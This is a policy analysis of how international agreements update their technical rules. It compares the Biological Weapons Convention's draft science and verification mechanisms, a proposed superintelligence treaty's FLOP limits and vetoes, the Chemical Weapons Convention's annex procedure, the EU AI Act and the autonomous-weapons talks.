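Under the October calendar, the Review Group meets within 90 days of the December annual meeting, the committee meets later in the year, and the results go to the next annual meeting. A discovery published in May 2029 would miss that year's Review Group. The experts would take it up in early 2030 and report that December, 19 months after publication. That is much faster than the six years genome editing waited to become a set topic, but still slow for AI. This estimate also assumes that the discovery falls under an approved topic.

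The experts' independence is less secure. Several delegations wanted each expert to declare conflicts of interest. Meyer asked what would happen to an expert who lied, and nobody had a firm answer. Britain suggested that the chair of the body concerned could review the expert's membership. India proposed making the declaration voluntary, and Russia saw no need for the paragraph, arguing that groundless accusations could be used to block the experts' work.

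The clause on renewal may matter most in the long run. In February some delegates wanted the mechanisms to continue until a Review Conference ended them, while others wanted each conference to renew them. The August text requires renewal. If the conference decides by consensus, as it always has, one government could close the science mechanism by refusing to renew it. If the mechanism continued by default, closing it would require every government's consent. The October draft uses this safer default for the Implementation Support Unit, which would continue unless the states parties decide otherwise.

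### An American offer of AI verification

In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would pioneer "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" to enforce the ban on biological weapons. The offer was surprising because the United States had ended the protocol talks in 2001. CBW Events cautioned that the system might leak secrets if governments shared it and trained it on classified information, and that governments might not trust a finding of cheating if nobody could explain how the system had reached it.

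The United States held a side event on the idea in Geneva on 15 December 2025, attended by Thomas DiNanno, its under secretary of state for arms control. Many aspects remained unresolved, and the daily CBW Events reports on the August 2026 session record no further step. Software could help sort declarations or spot odd patterns in trade and publications, but it would still need data that governments are not obliged to provide, and someone would still need the right to visit suspect sites. The Working Group has been unable to agree even to negotiate powers to demand such data or make such visits.

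### 2027 or 2032

The science mechanism shows how long the Convention's states parties can take to act on an idea that most of them like. They made science a standing item for their annual meetings in 2011, and in 2022 they decided in principle to create an advisory mechanism. If the Tenth Review Conference adopts the details in 2027, the process will have taken 16 years, and a first annual report could hardly appear before 2028. If that conference only starts another process, the next chance is the Eleventh Review Conference in 2032, 21 years after science became a standing item and ten years after the decision in principle.

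Meyer raised this danger in August, when he urged delegates to find ways for the 2027 conference to put decisions into effect at once. One obstacle is the method that delegates favoured in February for selecting committee members. It requires the mechanism's chair to prepare the list of members before the Review Conference meets, but the mechanism will have no chair until the conference has created it. Without a special arrangement for the first round, the conference could create a committee and have nobody to appoint to it.

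Verification is further behind. The October draft would give the new group 20 days of meetings a year and have it report to the 2032 conference, which could then decide whether to negotiate, 31 years after the protocol talks collapsed. The Implementation Support Unit estimated that the meetings would cost about $600,000 a year, roughly 30 per cent of the Convention's current annual budget.

On 5 December 2026 the Working Group had five of its 60 days left. Its final session was due to run from 7 to 11 December, and the Meeting of States Parties, which is to set the dates of the Review Conference, was to follow from 14 to 16 December. Negotiators often make their last concessions only when time is nearly gone, so the open questions do not by themselves mean failure. But Bencini, on his last working day in Geneva in August, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding" and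 would fall back to where it stood in 2021. According to CBW Events, many governments would be unwilling to pay for four more years of talks. A few delegates had begun to talk quietly about using a different forum. Guthrie thinks the Geneva Protocol of 1925 would be an obvious choice. It has no equivalent of Article X, so governments could arrange scientific advice there without having to balance it with a cooperation mechanism.

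## Update rules in AI agreements, 2023 to 2026

At a summit in Britain in November 2023, more than 20 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged serious risks from advanced AI and called for international cooperation. The countries set no limits on AI, so they needed no rule for updating such limits. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues compared five security arrangements and drew mainly a warning about verification from the Biological Weapons Convention.

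The evidence on updating comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of governments that agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods whose export they should control. Its yearly revisions and expert group seem like what an AI agreement would need, but members decide by consensus, and Russia has used its position to impede updates since it invaded Ukraine. Other members have had to introduce their own controls outside the arrangement, and they cannot expel Russia because the arrangement has no expulsion procedure.

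Wasil and colleagues concluded that consensus can cause gridlock and that an AI institution would need strong technical staff. They did not draft a rule for changing an agreement.

### Two governments and a technical body

A full draft followed in November 2025 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training a system. They limit the computation used in training instead, counted in arithmetic operations, or FLOP:

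- Above 10^24 FLOP, the draft bans training.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors must approve each run.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no permission.

A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of existing models. The ban would have covered some models of the time, such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

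An expert staff called the Coalition Technical Body would propose changes to these numbers. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would sit above it, and either government could veto a change. The draft is ambiguous about whether a change would take effect if neither government responded.

If waiting would pose a security risk, the technical body's Director-General could act alone to immediately change the training limits, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of banned research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it. The draft neither prohibits nor clearly permits reissuing the same order on day 31. The two governments must agree on each Director-General, so a dispute over a successor could leave nobody able to make emergency changes.

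Amendments to the treaty's articles need only the consent of the Executive Council. Other countries may suggest amendments but cannot vote on them, even though they are bound by the result.

The draft also provides for a review conference every three years, and its commentary cites Article XII of the Convention as a precedent. Scher and colleagues chose three years instead of five because AI changes quickly, and say even three may be too long. Unlike Article XII, their wording requires the Executive Council to keep convening conferences. But these conferences could only assess the agreement, much as the Convention's old expert meetings could only hold discussions.

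The technical body would have more evidence than the scientists in the advisory mechanism under negotiation in Geneva, because it could test models trained within the limits. It could use the results to propose new numerical limits.

### What a delay would cost

A fixed compute limit becomes less restrictive over time because better algorithms need less computation to reach the same capability. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold efficiency gain each year. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate about sixfold. If efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a training run at the limit can match one that would have needed *g^t* times as much computation when the limit was set.

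| Time since the limit was set | Threefold yearly gain | Sixfold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.09 times | 1.16 times |
| 1 year | 3 times | 6 times |
| 3 years | 27 times | 216 times |
| 5 years | 243 times | 7,776 times |

A delay of thirty days therefore matters little, but a delay of three years could defeat the purpose of the limit. The banned range starts at 100 times the compute at which the unsupervised range ends. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, they would close that gap in about two years and seven months, five months before the first review conference. A run of 10^22 FLOP, which nobody has to report, could then achieve what took 10^24 FLOP on the day the treaty began. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 and which an owner could keep outside monitored facilities, could finish such a run in just over a week. If efficiency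 only tripled each year, closing the gap would take 4.2 years, which falls between the first and second conferences.

These figures rest on the assumptions that the gain is steady, that methods developed on large runs work equally well on small ones, and that research continues as before. But the draft would ban research that makes AI training more efficient. If, for illustration, the ban reduced the gain to 1.5 times a year, the limit would loosen by a factor of 3.4 in three years, and closing the hundredfold gap would take more than 11 years. An effective research ban would therefore allow a much slower update process, though it is also among the hardest parts of the agreement to verify.

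Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. The emergency power would suit such a jump if both governments then agreed to keep the change.

### Consensus as brake and safeguard

Scher and colleagues regard the double veto as protection, because a government under pressure from its own AI companies could not relax the limits without persuading its rival. The Convention's record supports them to some extent, since the need for consensus also kept Iran from getting its narrower reading of the treaty adopted.

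A deadlock affects the two agreements differently. The Convention defines its ban by purpose, so the ban still covers new inventions when delegates fail to agree. When the two governments fail to agree on a new compute limit, the old number stays in force while the models it permits become more capable. The government that wants looser limits therefore only has to refuse every proposal, while the one that wants to keep the limits as strict as they were needs its rival's consent to each new number. The emergency rule also favors looser limits, since a tighter limit lapses if either government withholds approval.

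In one part of the draft, by contrast, deadlock favours caution. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, so a new technique stays forbidden until the technical body adds it. Drafters could treat the compute limit similarly by having it fall each year unless both governments agreed to hold it. Whoever wanted more computation would then have to make the case for it, but the limit would eventually fall low enough to affect ordinary computer users, and inspectors could not enforce it.

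An earlier version of the treaty, published as *Article XIV* on the website of the 2025 superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, distributed the vetoes differently. Its technical staff could change definitions and methods if a majority of the Executive Council approved, so no single government could have blocked a new number if the Council had more than two members. Amending the articles was much harder, because a third of the member states had to support considering an amendment and then every member had to accept it. On a faster route, an amendment that the Executive Council recommended would pass unless a member rejected it within 90 days.

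The earlier version looks better for keeping technical limits current. But it would have let other countries outvote the United States or China on how much AI training each could do at home, and neither government seems likely to accept that.

### Few members or many

James Lewis, a technology policy specialist writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that each additional participant makes an AI agreement harder to reach. He would not start at the United Nations. He thinks agreement depends on the leaders of the major nuclear powers and that a deal without China would have limited value. He also doubts that anyone yet understands AI well enough to write durable thresholds like those for missiles, which specify range and payload. A range of 300 kilometres means the same today as it did in the 1980s. The calculation above suggests he is right to doubt that a FLOP limit would last as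 well.

Lewis considers new AI agreements premature and would amend existing non-proliferation treaties instead. This alternative is less convincing because the Convention is the obvious candidate for covering AI-designed pathogens, and its members have never amended it.

Members of a small group can also fall out. Wasil and colleagues point to New START, a two-member treaty and the last one limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over Western support for Ukraine. Consensus is also a weaker safeguard in a small group. If the United States and China both wanted to relax the limits in Scher and colleagues' draft, no other country could stop them.

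The other members would have little recourse. They could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but only by giving up their large chip clusters or making them permanently unusable. After withdrawing, they could still face sanctions, sabotage or military strikes if other countries had credible evidence that they were working towards superintelligence. A government that feared superintelligence enough might accept these terms, even though two rivals could rewrite the rules without its consent.

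### Deciding when to relax

An AI agreement would also need a way to loosen its limits once AI became safer to build. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) looked at eight cases, including the Convention, and found that none set conditions for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Most of the treaties instead set out how a dissatisfied member can leave.

Finke compares several possible triggers for raising a compute limit. A fixed date is easy to verify, but it would arrive whether or not the danger had passed, and companies could spend the years before it preparing to race. Progress in safety research and in society's preparedness would be a more accurate guide, but there is no agreed way to measure it. An absence of accidents is weak evidence that a higher limit is safe, because it concerns only the systems the agreement still allowed. Somebody who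 wanted the limits to continue could also cause incidents on purpose.

Finke therefore recommends imposing the limits first and working out the conditions later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could withdraw with four months' notice. Finke bases that period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date, to give members time to respond if an outsider started to catch up.

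Under this plan, the limits would end if governments could not agree on anything after five years. That might make the agreement easier to sign, since no government would risk being trapped in it. But a government that wanted the limits gone could reject every set of conditions and then refuse the extension. As a partial remedy, Finke suggests naming a smaller group of signatories whose agreement would be enough to approve the conditions. Scher and colleagues' draft, by contrast, has no end date, and its restrictions formally remain in force until both leading governments agree to lift them.

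### The chemical weapons route

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a middle way between consensus and rule by two powers. Its Article XV separates amendments to the treaty from technical changes to its annexes, and Scher and colleagues mention it as language their own draft could borrow. A technical change goes through these steps:

1. A member government sends its proposal to the director-general of the treaty's permanent organisation, the OPCW, who circulates it and assesses the consequences within 60 days.
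2. Within 90 days of receiving the proposal, the organisation's Executive Council of 41 governments recommends adopting or rejecting it. The Council can do this by a two-thirds majority.
3. The recommendation stands unless a member objects within another 90 days.
4. If one does, the annual conference of all members decides. It tries for consensus first but can then approve the change by two thirds of those voting.
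5. The change normally takes effect for every member 180 days after the director-general announces its approval.

An objection therefore delays a proposal but does not defeat it. A government also cannot remain bound by the old list, whereas it could remain bound by the old text after an amendment to the Biological Weapons Convention. The director-general reminded delegates that no parliament has to ratify the change (OPCW, 2019).

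Members first used the procedure to change the lists of chemicals after attackers used a Novichok nerve agent against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England in March 2018. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed listing Novichok agents. According to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, Russia objected at first, but changed its position once other governments accepted its proposal to list further chemicals. The conference adopted two decisions on 27 November 2019. The director-general notified members on 10 December, and the changes took effect on 7 June 2020 (OPCW, 2020).

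The listing of Novichok agents under the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect 27 months after the Salisbury attack. If a compute limit took as long to change and efficiency grew sixfold a year, the limit would become about 56 times looser in the meantime. Even without an objection, the convention's procedure can take 360 days, enough for the limit to loosen nearly sixfold. The delay was less serious for chemicals because the convention also bans weapons by purpose, so using Novichok to poison somebody was already illegal. Listing the agents added duties to declare them and accept inspections. An AI agreement that relied only on a compute limit would have no ban by purpose.

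### Rules and bodies that already exist

The European Union has the fastest procedure for changing a compute threshold. Its AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and gives the developers of such models extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission can raise or lower that figure itself. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, where member governments sit, objects within three months. Either body can extend this period to six months. An objection needs a majority of the Parliament's members or a qualified majority of governments, so no single country can block an update.

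This works because EU members have already given lawmaking powers to common institutions. Few governments would give the same powers to a world body. The figure also falls only if the Commission decides to lower it.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty creates a Conference of the Parties that can discuss how to interpret it and suggest changes, but an amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it. This rule is stricter than the Biological Weapons Convention's, but the strictness matters less here because the treaty sets out general duties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and contains no technical limits that could go out of date.

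In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two more bodies, a scientific panel of 40 experts that writes a yearly report and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss the panel's findings. The Dialogue's first meetings are planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can make rules. But the General Assembly can decide by majority vote, and in February 2026, less than six months after creating the panel, it appointed the panel's members over American objections. The Convention's members are still negotiating a scientific panel of their own.

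### Autonomous weapons

The talks on weapons that choose and attack targets without human control are the closest parallel to the Biological Weapons Convention's meetings. They are held in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members. According to a United Nations transcript, a group of government experts worked on the subject for three years and adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The treaty's Review Conference then met in November to decide what to do next.

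Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiating binding rules. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that a clear majority supported a negotiation lasting until 2028. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for such a treaty. In Løvold's account, Russia blocked the agenda on Monday, and by Thursday evening the important parts of the proposal were all in square brackets. In the early hours of Saturday 21 November, supporters gave up the promise of a binding protocol and offered to "negotiate" an instrument of unsettled legal status. Russia reportedly objected to that verb and to any mention of prohibitions. By 3:30 both had been removed, and the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

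ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, still called the result a significant achievement. This keeps the subject on the agenda until 2028, but the new mandate repeats the consensus rule that had just weakened the result.

Brazil's ambassador Meyer, the chair of the Convention's Working Group, said, "Diplomats are very slow." Løvold argues that governments serious about binding rules should now pursue them elsewhere. Governments did this for landmines in the 1990s, after the same consensus-run treaty had produced only partial limits. They agreed on a complete ban, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined it.
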